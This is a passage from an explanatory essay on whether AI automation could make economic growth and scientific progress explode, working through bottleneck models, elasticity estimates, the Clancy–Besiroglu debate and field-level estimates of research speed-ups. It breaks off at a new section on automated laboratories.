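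This is what we would expect if σ is below 1, but it doesn't show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.8, and the gains from cognitive work depend heavily on which it is. The figures come from a December 2024 release, so they exclude the huge spending on AI data centres since then.

### How much automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti also used their model to estimate how much of America's past growth depended on automation. Their data for private business cover 1950 to 2023, a period in which total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year. They studied agriculture over almost the same period, and computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. Official statistics cover output, labour, capital and what each earns, but no agency records which tasks machines do, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the literature for that information.

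Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list 100 to 150 essential tasks in a sector that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. ChatGPT then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at roughly ten-year intervals, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the results. On this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

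The next step separates better machines from better workers. Labour's productivity, adjusted for its share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. As machines take over tasks, the same workers can concentrate on fewer of them, and in the model this accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percent a year. That leaves roughly −0.1 percent for people getting better at their tasks and for all other gains. Better machines must therefore explain nearly all the growth in productivity. Machines' tasks make up only about 35 percent of costs, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. (The "at least" depends on an assumption that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs.)

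Jones and Tonetti then imagine that firms gave machines no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the same pace. The tasks already done by machines would have become so cheap that their share of costs fell almost to zero, compared with 42 percent in reality. Further improvements would hardly have mattered, and 87 percent of productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared. Firms switch a task to a machine when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine improves in a way the worker would not have.

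But the 87 percent depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate, the machines' advantage over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and they leave the figure for lost growth blank. Their method gives only a minimum for that loss, which could be at most a few percent with so small an advantage. In the January slides, which used a σ of 0.5, halving the rate cut the minimum from 134 percent, which means productivity would have fallen without new automation, to 45 percent. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

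A chatbot's estimate of how much of tyre-fitting was mechanised in 1957 could quite possibly be off by a factor of two. Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times. In the prompt they print for the car industry, they tell ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, presumably a leftover from the agriculture version.

The mechanism is more convincing than the number. When tasks are complements, improving machines at the tasks they already do brings diminishing gains, so growth depends on giving them new tasks. This need not count against transformative AI, because AI may be unusually good at taking on new tasks.

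### Whether the bottlenecks would last

Every estimate of σ comes from a time before AI could do much of people's work. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects to the whole model on these grounds, arguing that numbers fitted to the last 40 years or more may no longer hold after recent progress in AI. The objection is reasonable, but σ partly reflects what people want, and they will still want houses however cheap writing becomes. To change σ, AI would have to change how well one task's output replaces another's, not just do some tasks extremely well.

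Bayesian Investor argues that σ will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and expects general-purpose robots to make this happen by around 2030. This is a disagreement about s, because if machines can do everything, s is 100 percent and the formula puts no limit on output at any σ. Bayesian Investor still expects weak links after 2030, such as energy, and σ would affect how tightly those limit growth, but machines can build more power stations much faster than a population can grow.

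A stronger objection is that bottlenecks attract investment, because the scarcer a step becomes, the more people can earn by speeding it up. Jones and Tonetti's model instead spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, models machines that improve with data from the tasks they do. When tasks are complements, firms put extra capital into the tasks with the least data, and the spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another model, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Both results depend on machines being able to learn the scarce tasks at a reasonable pace.

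People can also reorganise work to need less of the scarce step. Factories did this with electricity, but slowly. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) cites the economic historian Paul David, who called the factory built around the electric dynamo a "long-delayed and far from automatic business". The transition took until the 1940s, some sixty years after Edison's first power stations. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for some redesign because they define tasks broadly. Tilling the soil is one task, whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox or with a GPS-guided tractor, and a new method counts as higher productivity at that task.

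That approach works less well for entirely new goods, which can replace old ones instead of improving them. Recordings let millions of people hear a string quartet without hiring four musicians, and video calls have replaced some office space, so buildings are not quite as essential as they look in Ramani and Wang's example. In effect, σ is higher over decades than over a few years. Jones and Tonetti tried a version of their model in which new goods bring new tasks and report that it gives many of the same predictions, though they leave a fuller study for later. How much new goods help will probably vary a great deal by sector, since a recording is a decent substitute for a concert but hip replacements don't yet have a comparable substitute.

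## Automating most of invention compared with automating all of it

Bottlenecks in invention matter even more than bottlenecks in construction or concerts, because new ideas keep living standards rising. In the same paper that brought Baumol's insight to AI, Aghion and colleagues also applied the task model to research. They found that growth can keep accelerating if machines do every research task, but stays steady if people still have to do some of the essential ones, even when machines do nearly everything else.

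### Human inventors, robot inventors and a mixture

In *What if we could automate invention?*, Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, explains this result with a parable. He measures technology by how much energy a civilisation can use, and each step up is a tenfold increase. Everyone in his imaginary world works full-time as an inventor, and each step takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the one before.

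With human inventors, each step takes about a century. Each step requires twice as much work as the last, and the population, which grows by 0.7 percent a year, takes about that long to double. If the population stopped growing, each step would take twice as long as the last.

If robots do all the inventing, economic growth can increase the number of inventors, because a bigger economy can build more robots, whereas it doesn't lead people to have more children. Clancy assumes that the number of robots grows tenfold after each step. Each step takes twice as much work as the last, but ten times as many inventors finish it in a fifth of the time, so a step that took a century is followed by steps of 20 years, 4 years and less than one year. The series 20 + 4 + 0.8 + … adds up to 25, so infinitely many steps would fit into 25 years, which is what economists mean by a singularity. Clancy doesn't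 expect one, since the speed of light alone would prevent it. For growth to accelerate, the number of robots has to more than double at each step, because the work doubles.

In the third version, people and machines share the work, and a step is complete only when every task is done. Each year, machines take on 2.3 percent of the tasks people still do, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. The number of people on each remaining task therefore grows by 3 percent a year, with 0.7 percentage points from population growth and 2.3 from automation. It doubles about every 23 years, so each step takes about that long.

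That is over four times as fast as with people alone, but it never gets faster. Machines do 90 percent of the original tasks after a century and 99 percent after two, but a step still takes 23 years. Clancy compares this to a class project where the teacher won't let anyone leave until everyone has finished.

### Why the rate matters and the level does not

Suppose that machines take over half of all tasks overnight and then no more. Each remaining task now has twice as many people working on it, so the next step takes 59 years instead of 100. But the work keeps getting harder and machines are no longer freeing anyone to help, so the following steps take 74 and 85 years, and the pace gradually returns to one step a century. The civilisation stays one step ahead of where it would have been, but to stay faster it has to keep automating. The number of people stops mattering only when machines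 do everything, and the pace then depends on how fast the robot population grows.

Aghion and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run growth of knowledge that makes the same point:

g = [n + θ/(1−σ)] / β

Here n is the growth rate of the number of researchers, and θ is the fraction of the remaining human research tasks that machines take over each year. As before, β measures how much harder research becomes as knowledge accumulates, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, this time between research tasks. The formula doesn't include the share of tasks that machines already do. Clancy's parable corresponds to a σ of zero, where doing more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another.

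Nobody has a good estimate of θ for research. If it were 1.7 percent, as Jones and Tonetti estimated for private business, then with a σ of 0.3, a β of 3 and 1 percent more researchers each year, knowledge would grow by 1.1 percent a year, compared with 0.3 percent without automation. For knowledge to grow ten times as fast, at 11 percent a year, machines would have to take over about 23 percent of the remaining tasks every year. They would take over more than 90 percent of those tasks in a decade, and then have to keep up that rate on the hardest ones.

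The steady growth depends on the assumption that machines take over a constant fraction of what is left. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider a different pattern, in which machines take over 1 percent of the original tasks every year. That sounds similar, but it is a growing fraction of a shrinking remainder. In Clancy's world it would work out as follows:

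| Tasks people still do | Share of these that machines take over in a year | Time per step at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 41 years |
| 50% | 2% | 26 years |
| 10% | 10% | 6.5 years |
| 5% | 20% | 3.3 years |

The history of automation looks more like Clancy's version. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of remaining human tasks automated each year has been fairly stable in US private business since 1950, with a slight fall after 2000, but rose substantially in software. These are the same rough ChatGPT figures as before, and they come from a period when human engineers had to work out how to automate each task, so they are only weak evidence about AI.

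### Whether every task is essential

Clancy thinks the most critical assumption in his parable is that every task is essential. He gives the example of robots that can analyse data but can't run experiments. If scientists could make just as many discoveries with far fewer experiments and much more analysis, growth would accelerate almost as if robots could do both.

How far this can go depends on σ. Suppose that experiments and analysis have equal weight in research, and that analysis becomes unlimited. With a σ of 0.3, scientists could make the same number of discoveries with 26 percent fewer experiments. They could do without half of the experiments at 0.5, seven-eighths at 0.75, and all but 1 in 500 at 0.9. Experiments are strictly essential in all four cases, but in the last one they would hold research back very little. Clancy believes that the human tasks are bottlenecks in a large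 part of innovation, but this is a judgement, because the published estimates of σ come from factories and other businesses, not research.

Aghion and colleagues show that growth can explode while people still do some of the work if σ is exactly 1. If machines do the same fraction x of the tasks in research and in production, and doubling knowledge doubles output, their condition for an explosion simplifies to x/(1−x) > β. With a β of 3, machines would have to do more than three-quarters of the tasks. If σ were above 1, researchers would not be necessary, and growth should have exploded already just from businesses accumulating equipment. It hasn't, which is a good reason to think σ in research is not above 1, although it doesn't show how far below 1 it is.

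### Three long-run cases

Jones and Tonetti distinguish three ways automation could end. In the first, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. This happens in their model once wages are so high that machines are cheaper than people at everything. In the second, people keep some tasks forever. In the third, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

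For the case where people keep some tasks, Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines become infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks and never do the other 5 percent. Output is then multiplied by

(1/0.05)^(σ/(1−σ)) = 20^(σ/(1−σ))

At a σ of 0.3 the exponent is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and output rises to about 3.6 times its original level. Like the earlier figure for cognitive work, this assumes that nobody changes jobs. If everyone else moved to the last 5 percent of tasks and did the work equally well, each of those tasks would have 20 times as much labour, and output would rise by a further factor of 20:

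| Tasks left to people | σ | Others stop working | Everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.3 | 1.8 times | 7.2 times |
| 10% | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 5% | 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 10% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

A 3.6-fold rise over 20 years means growth of 6.6 percent a year, and a 72-fold rise means 24 percent. So incomplete automation could bring two decades of transformative growth, if it happened quickly and people retrained easily. Charles Jones says that an acceleration requires machines to take over "the vast majority" of the weak links, not all of them. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

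Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include calming a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Few of their examples are steps in invention, though another, negotiating a delicate business deal, could be. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek doubt that people can stay ahead of machines by moving to new kinds of work. They accept that new and often more complex tasks keep appearing, and that counting only today's tasks may therefore make full automation look closer than it is. But people have a finite set of abilities, and machines that had all of them could do the new tasks too.

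Growth is less predictable if the human share shrinks towards zero. In Jones and Tonetti's model, it then depends on a number, Φ, which measures how strongly new ideas lead to further ideas through better machines and a larger economy. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at Φ/(1−Φ) times the growth rate of the population. With figures from American private business, Φ is 0.95, so if the population grew by 1 percent a year, the economy would eventually grow by 19 percent a year. If Φ were 0.90, the economy would eventually grow by only 9 percent a year. Nobody can measure Φ nearly that precisely, and the economy would approach either rate very slowly.

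A growth rate of 19 percent seems to contradict Clancy's parable, in which people also keep an ever-smaller share of the work. But Clancy assumes a fixed rate of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas make machines better, so firms automate faster, which leads to more ideas.

Automating every task is not quite enough for an explosion either, because machines might not get much better at an essential one. Aghion and colleagues give the example of power stations, which have become only modestly more efficient. The laws of thermodynamics limit how efficient they can get.

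### Whether invention has to be automated at all

Trammell and Korinek conclude in their review that automating production may matter more than automating research. If machines could do all the work of making things, they could also make more machines, and the economy could grow as fast as the machines multiplied. This growth would require no further research breakthroughs, although ordinary technical progress would help.

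Natural resources would eventually limit this process, so Trammell and Korinek include a fixed factor, such as land, that receives 5 percent of income. In their model, long-run growth equals productivity growth divided by the share of income that does not go to capital. If productivity grows by 1.2 percent a year and capital receives a third of income, roughly its current share, the economy grows by 1.8 percent a year. If machines replace all labour, capital receives 95 percent of income and growth rises to 1.2/0.05, or 24 percent, which would be transformative even if research went no faster than today.

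Automating research alone has a much weaker effect in the long run. If production still needs people and their number is constant, each doubling of knowledge doubles output, so the economy can afford twice as many robot researchers. But if β is 3, it needs eight times as many to double knowledge again in the same time. Unlike Clancy's robots, these multiply more slowly than the work does, and each doubling takes four times as long as the last. With a growing population, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research raises long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to a half. Aghion and colleagues make a similar point about ideas that get harder to find, writing that AI might be a better fisherman but "wouldn't change what is in the pond".

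Automated research might do better than this for several reasons. Average ability among human researchers has probably fallen as the profession has grown, while a company can run any number of copies of its best AI. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that, after correcting for this, β is in effect about 1.7, which is a big improvement, but growth explodes only if β is below 1. They also expect a temporary burst. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, and that capacity has been doubling every ten months.

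The burst could have a permanent effect if it produced robots able to take over production, so automated research may matter mostly as a way to automate production sooner. If automating production alone is enough, Ramani and Wang's first premise, that AI has to improve every essential step of innovation, is too strong. But machines that could do all the physical work of an economy would already have overcome many of the obstacles that Ramani and Wang find so daunting.

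### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, set out three arguments for explosive growth. The first is that once AI can replace workers throughout the economy, more output pays for more AI workers, which produce more goods and more ideas. This makes growth accelerate even at the β of 3 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply.

The second argument doesn't depend on new ideas. If the hardware for an AI worker cost $15,000 and the economy saved a fifth of its income, output could grow by 30 percent a year just from building more AI workers. That price assumes matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If it takes ten times as many, the argument fails at 2023 prices, though chips keep getting cheaper.

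Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument is based on the 100-fold gain in the table above, which comes from automating 90 percent of tasks at a σ of 0.5. They rely on it less than on the other two because the gain might be spread over a long time. They also consider nine objections, including regulation, scarce resources and slow automation, and find that most are not convincing reasons to rule out explosive growth. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

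Epoch AI later built a more detailed model, and *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that it produces surges in growth more easily than expected. Erdil and Besiroglu went on to found Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, they were still convinced that explosive growth would come but did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. These two views are consistent if growth comes mainly from automating the whole economy rather than research.

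Besiroglu had already argued the case in 2023 against a sceptic, Clancy, in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk. Both assumed that AI would be able to do most or all of what people do, but they disagreed about whether growth would then be at least ten times as fast for a decade or more. Besiroglu gave this a 65 percent chance and Clancy 10 to 20 percent.

Clancy's best argument is that growth held steady through more than a century of automation, even though displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks and rising wages gave firms good reason to automate those too. Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to keep slowing AI down, none of them decisive alone. For example, crops take time to grow, and audiences want to watch human performers. Sectors without a bottleneck may progress explosively, but he expects the Baumol effect to shrink their share of the economy.

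Besiroglu replied that past automation was slow because engineers had to mechanise one small part of production at a time and then reorganise everything around it. An AI with general abilities could take over many tasks at once, and companies can buy more computing power for it. He expected computing power to grow within a few decades from enough to automate the first 20 percent of tasks to enough to automate 90 percent.

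He also argued that the number of digital workers could overcome partial bottlenecks. If AI could do 75 percent of tasks, he thought that ten times as many digital workers would have at least as much effect as doubling all human labour. This is cautious if σ is 0.5, since three times as many would be enough. But if σ is 0.3, no number would be enough unless the displaced people moved to the remaining tasks. His reply therefore depends on the value of σ and how easily people can change jobs, as do the long-run cases in the table.

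Clancy's history is strong evidence that automation at the usual pace does not accelerate growth, but weaker evidence about much faster automation, which he agrees could make growth explode. Since 2023, Besiroglu has turned out to be largely right about thinking tasks, many of which AI learned to do within a few years of each other. Physical work, where Clancy expected many of the bottlenecks, has not been automated at a comparable pace. Clancy proposed that he and Besiroglu meet again once output per person has tripled, which would take 55 years at 2 percent growth and six years at 20 percent.

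## How much of research AI must do for tenfold progress

Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed about how much the tasks left to humans would limit AI. Benjamin Jones's model quantifies this limit for research. In his central case, progress can become ten times as fast once AI does slightly more than half of the tasks human researchers do now. That is far less than "nearly everything", but the result depends on AI being extraordinarily good at those tasks and on research money moving to the remaining ones.

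### A fixed budget and many tasks

Jones considers a laboratory, company or funding agency that wants to make as much progress as it can on a fixed budget. Its research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some. The organization gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would.

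How much progress the lab gets depends on what a unit of research effort costs. In the terms used so far, that cost is

P = [γ × m^(1−σ) + (1−γ) × h^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

Here γ is the share of tasks that machines do. The lab pays m for each unit of work a machine does on a task and h for each unit a person does. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so a low σ means strong bottlenecks. If P halves, the same budget buys twice as much progress.

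Jones describes bottlenecks with a different parameter, θ, where σ = 1/(1−θ). His central case is θ = −1, which gives σ = 1/2. He also tries θ = −1/2, which gives σ = 2/3.

Machines are much better at some tasks than at others, so m has to be an average, and the type of average matters. Suppose an AI is 100 times as productive as people at nine tasks out of ten and only equally productive at the tenth. Its ordinary average is about 90, but at a σ of 0.5 the average the model uses is about 28, because the weak task uses up so much of the budget. AI benchmarks usually report the ordinary average. Jones thinks that is reasonable for an exam but misleading for designing a rocket, where one mistake can ruin the whole design.

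### Infinitely capable machines

Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do and take on no new ones. The limit follows in the same way as the earlier one for total output. If machines receive a share s of spending, the term for human work makes up a fraction 1−s of P^(1−σ). As machine work becomes free, m falls to zero and only the human term remains. The new cost P′ then satisfies

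P′^(1−σ) = (1−s) × P^(1−σ)

and progress speeds up by a factor of

P / P′ = (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, so Jones sets s at one third. If σ is 0.5, research speeds up by a factor of (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. That is the most a lab could gain from perfect machines that took over none of its researchers' work.

Much of the machine share is spent on buildings, materials and instruments that smarter software would not improve. If AI covers only half of that share, the limit drops to (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44 times. An economy growing by 1.8 percent a year would then grow by 2.6 percent.

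Most of the gain also comes well before machines are infinitely productive. Doubling the productivity of all the lab's machines speeds up progress by 23 percent. A hundredfold improvement makes it 2.04 times as fast, which is close to the limit.

For the same s and σ, the formula for total output in the section on bottlenecks gave a factor of only 1.5. The difference comes from the budget. If a lab spends $1 million on machines and $2 million on people, unlimited machine work lets the same people produce 1.5 times as much, as in the output formula. The lab also no longer has to pay for machine work, so it can spend all $3 million on people and get 1.5 times as much done on every remaining task. Multiplying the two factors gives 2.25.

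### Taking over human tasks

AI would presumably also take over work that people do now. If people keep a fraction ρ of their current tasks and machines are infinitely good at everything else, the speed-up becomes

[ρ × (1−s)]^(−1/(1−σ))

With s at one third and σ at 0.5, progress can be at most four times as fast if AI automates 25 percent of human tasks, and at most 225 times as fast if it automates 90 percent. For tenfold progress, AI has to automate about 53 percent.

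Machines don't need to be infinitely good if they do more of the work. Jones assumes that machines already do half of all research tasks, and his formula then gives these requirements for tenfold progress:

| Current human tasks that AI takes over | Required rise in average machine productivity |
|---|---|
| 50% | Impossible (ninefold progress at most) |
| 55% | About 1,000 times |
| 60% | About 100 times |
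| 80% | About 10 times |
| 100% | About 4 times |

Raising the share of tasks AI does from 55 to 60 percent cuts the productivity it needs by a factor of nearly ten. This is why Jones thinks the breadth of AI's abilities matters more than how far it surpasses people at any one of them. He applies this to Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of brilliant AIs running at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even these AIs would not bring tenfold progress if σ is 0.5 and more than half of researchers' tasks can't be done on a computer.

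The last row of the table shows why cost matters. Jones's starting figures imply that machines are now about four times as cost-effective as people at the tasks machines already do. If AI took over every remaining task with the same advantage, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. For tenfold progress, fully automated research would have to be about 18 times as cost-effective as people. An AI that could do all of a scientist's work for a scientist's salary would not increase the amount of research a fixed budget buys, though it might attract bigger budgets.

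### What the threshold depends on

The figure of 53 percent is sensitive to σ, and to whether the lab can shift its spending. Suppose that it can't, perhaps because nobody else has the skills for the remaining tasks. Each of those tasks then gets the same amount of human work as before, and the output formula applies. With infinitely capable AI and s at one third, these are the shares of human tasks it would have to take over for tenfold progress:

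| σ | Spending moves to the remaining tasks | Human work on each remaining task is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 85% |
| 0.67 | 30% | 53% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 30% |

The sceptics' claim that AI must do nearly everything is right in the top right corner of this table and far too strong elsewhere. Even if no task could replace another (σ = 0), AI would need to take over only 85 percent of human tasks, as long as spending could move between tasks.

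Jones assumes that it can, and that hiring more people for the remaining tasks doesn't raise their wages, noting that research is only about 3 percent of the economy. This assumption is good for one lab but weaker for all of science at once, since every lab would be competing for the same skilled experimenters, who take years to train. The realistic threshold is probably between the two columns.

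The threshold is also higher if AI can't improve all of the equipment that labs use. The table assumes AI can make all of it infinitely productive. If AI can do that for only half of the equipment, measured by current spending, and σ is 0.5, it has to automate 78 percent of human tasks for tenfold progress. If it can't improve any of the existing equipment, even replacing every researcher for free would make progress only nine times as fast.

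These are all initial speed-ups, and they shrink as research runs into diminishing returns. With a β of 3, a lab that started out ten times as fast would be only 1.25 times as fast as before by the time knowledge had doubled.

### Evidence on bottlenecks in research

The best direct evidence for a σ of 0.5 in research comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They estimated how team members combine to produce a paper or patent in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. In every field, θ was below zero, and so σ was below 1. The median θ was about −1, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.5.

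But Ahmadpoor and Jones varied the people, not the machines. Their result means that a strong colleague only partly makes up for a weak one. It is quite a leap from that to estimating how well unlimited data analysis makes up for a shortage of experiments. Jones acknowledges the difference in a footnote and says the same analytic principles apply. That is true of the estimation method, but the number could easily be different for machines.

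He adds indirect evidence. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program speeds up when one part does, has the same form as a σ of 0.5. The history of research tools also suggests strong bottlenecks. Telescopes and spectrometers outperform human senses almost without limit, yet the fields that use them did not speed up to match. Jones also cites a comment by the economist Bronwyn Hall that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important ones. The model doesn't include the new human tasks that new tools can create.

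Other researchers assume much weaker bottlenecks. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in AI software as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour can be human or AI and compute runs the experiments, so σ is 1. With compute fixed, 66 times as much labour would bring tenfold progress. If σ were 0.5 and labour had the same initial weight, no amount of labour could raise progress more than 2.2-fold. Tadepalli offers the equation as one possible description of the relationship, and his main conclusion doesn't depend on it.

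*Bridging Distant Ideas* also builds on Jones's approach with a σ of 1, and finds a different obstacle. AI makes it easier for a firm to combine ideas from distant fields, but it also helps rivals, so each invention earns profits for a shorter time before a better one displaces it. Beyond some level of automation, firms may therefore prefer smaller, safer improvements, and innovations would come more often but each would add less.

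We could estimate σ better by giving some researchers better machines and measuring the change in their output. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has run a trial of roughly this kind. In March 2026 it recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) and gave 400 of them free use of its own agent for two months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months they had started 14 percent more empirical projects than a control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers.

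We would expect this result if the agent sped up the early steps and something else held up the later ones. However, six months is a short time to finish a social science paper. The two groups also differed little in their use of AI for analysis, at 42 percent of the researchers with free access and 35 percent of the control group. The trial's results are compatible with strong bottlenecks but can't be used to estimate σ.

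Survey evidence also suggests that work is piling up. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. The scientists spent most of that time on more research, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. In the model's terms, the tasks that AI speeds up are producing more than the slower tasks can absorb.

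Jones suggests measuring σ with AI benchmarks. One benchmark, PaperBench, divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 individually graded tasks. The best AI system in its original test completed 21 percent of the work. Researchers could vary how much AI help people get with particular tasks and see how many more replications succeed. That would give an estimate of σ for machines, but only in machine learning, where experiments run on computers.

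### The double bottleneck

Tenfold progress in one field does not make the economy grow ten times as fast. Slow tasks hold back progress within each field, and slow fields then hold back the economy. Jones calls this the "double bottleneck".

Suppose AI raises productivity growth tenfold, from 1.8 to 18 percent a year, in half of the economy, while the other half stays at 1.8 percent. Overall growth jumps to about 10 percent at first, but the Baumol effect then shrinks the fast half's share of spending. If σ between the two halves is 0.5, and workers and capital move freely, that share falls from 50 percent to 32 percent after ten years and 19 percent after twenty. Overall growth slows to about 7 percent and then 5 percent, and eventually approaches 1.8 percent, even though productivity in the fast half keeps growing at 18 percent.

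Jones draws a parallel with health. People need many organs to keep working, so if cancer were cured, heart disease, stroke and dementia would still limit how long they live. Greatly extending healthy life would take progress against nearly all of these diseases.

So AI would have to pass the threshold in most fields that matter for the economy, including those it is least suited to. But even if only half the economy grew very fast, living standards in the example would rise to nearly four times their original level in twenty years, compared with about 1.4 times at the old rate.

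### Estimates for different fields

Benjamin Jones has since helped to apply this kind of model to particular sciences. He, Johannes Hermle and Lukas Althoff are the lead authors of Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), which combines an economic model with records of how scientists use Claude. Its scenarios hold the research budget constant. Radar Digital's *Anthropic*, a news article on the study, gives the estimated increases in research output:

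| Field | Current AI, widely adopted | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

Biology and materials science resemble chemistry in the second scenario. By these estimates, AI that did all non-physical work would be transformative in Jones's tenfold sense for computer science and statistics, but not for the laboratory sciences.

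According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, current AI could take over 27 to 52 percent of the hours researchers spend on a project, with a median of 38 percent. If AI cost almost nothing and the lab put the saved money into more projects of the same kind, output would rise by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, which is close to the study's estimates for current AI. This suggests that nearly all of the estimated gain comes from saving researchers' time, and little from AI doing the work better than they would. Better work could matter a great deal if AI had better ideas.

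The task data come from SciNet, a data set that breaks research in 34 fields into 7,262 tasks and estimates how long researchers spend on each. Language models built much of SciNet, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study. Another language model then sorted 207,049 sessions with Claude into these tasks. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, it chose the right field 83 percent of the time and the right task 69 percent of the time. That is good enough for broad comparisons between fields but rather unreliable for individual tasks. The study presents the multiples as scenarios that follow from its assumptions, not as forecasts.

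Scientists' use of AI is uneven in roughly the way the scenarios assume. Park reports that gathering data takes 29 percent of research time but accounts for only about 12 percent of the sessions. Scientists hardly use Claude for the fifth of tasks that AI is least able to do, which includes most physical work. Generating ideas accounts for about 4 percent of sessions in the general version of Claude, although scientists surveyed for the study ranked it the most important activity for discovery. Data on ChatGPT use look similar. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages.

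SciNet also attributes 63 percent of researchers' working time to teaching, reviewing and other duties outside their own research. The study's time shares leave out these duties. AI could free up research time by taking over some of them, even in fields where it can't do much of the research.

In biology, chemistry and materials science, physical work takes up about 40 percent of research time. If AI did the other 60 percent for free and σ were 0.5, Jones's formula would give a speed-up of 6.3 times, counting only the cost of researchers. If equipment takes a third of the budget and AI doesn't improve it, the speed-up falls to 2.8 times. The study's estimate of three to four times lies between these figures. Leaving equipment out, a tenfold speed-up would require people to do no more than 32 percent of the work, so AI or robots would have to take over at least a fifth of the physical work.

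## Experiments, laboratories and other physical steps

Much research in biology, chemistry and materials science involves physical work, which AI has changed much less than desk work. Ramani and Wang wrote in The Gradient that growth was highly unlikely to accelerate greatly unless machines got better at manipulating the physical world. They saw many of today's bottlenecks in housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport, which all have a large physical component.

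Physical steps pose three different problems. People or robots have to handle things, for example by pipetting a fluid or repairing a pump. Scientists have to wait while cells grow, a coating ages or patients respond to a drug. Companies also have to build the factories and power stations that a new product needs.

| | Would better AI shorten it? | Would more robots? | Would more money? |
|---|---|---|---|
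| Handling | Yes, if it helps robots cope with unfamiliar objects | Yes | Yes, because it pays for technicians as well as robots |
| Waiting | Only by making some tests unnecessary | No | It pays for more tests at once, but each takes as long as before |
| Building | Somewhat, through better designs and planning | Yes, if they can do construction work | Often, up to a point |

### Moravec's paradox

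In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts as well as an adult, and very hard to give one the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The Gradient quotes Steven Pinker's 1994 summary, that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". The usual explanation is that evolution refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people use these skills without noticing how complicated they are. Today's AI also has a data problem, because language models learn from the enormous amount of text people had already written, but nobody has made a comparable record of what hands feel and do.

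Ramani and Wang's example of an "easy" problem that robots could not solve was tying shoelaces. Google DeepMind showed a two-armed robot doing it in 2024, so the paradox is now weaker as a claim about what robots can do at all, but it still holds for what they can do reliably. A video of a successful run can't show how reliable a robot is. If a laboratory procedure has 100 handling steps, a robot that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish without help only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will finish 90 percent of the time.

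Few good public figures exist on how often general-purpose robots fail in ordinary workplaces. Automated laboratories provide some indirect evidence, and they should be an easy case for robots because the benches don't move and the containers come in standard sizes.

### Laboratories that run themselves

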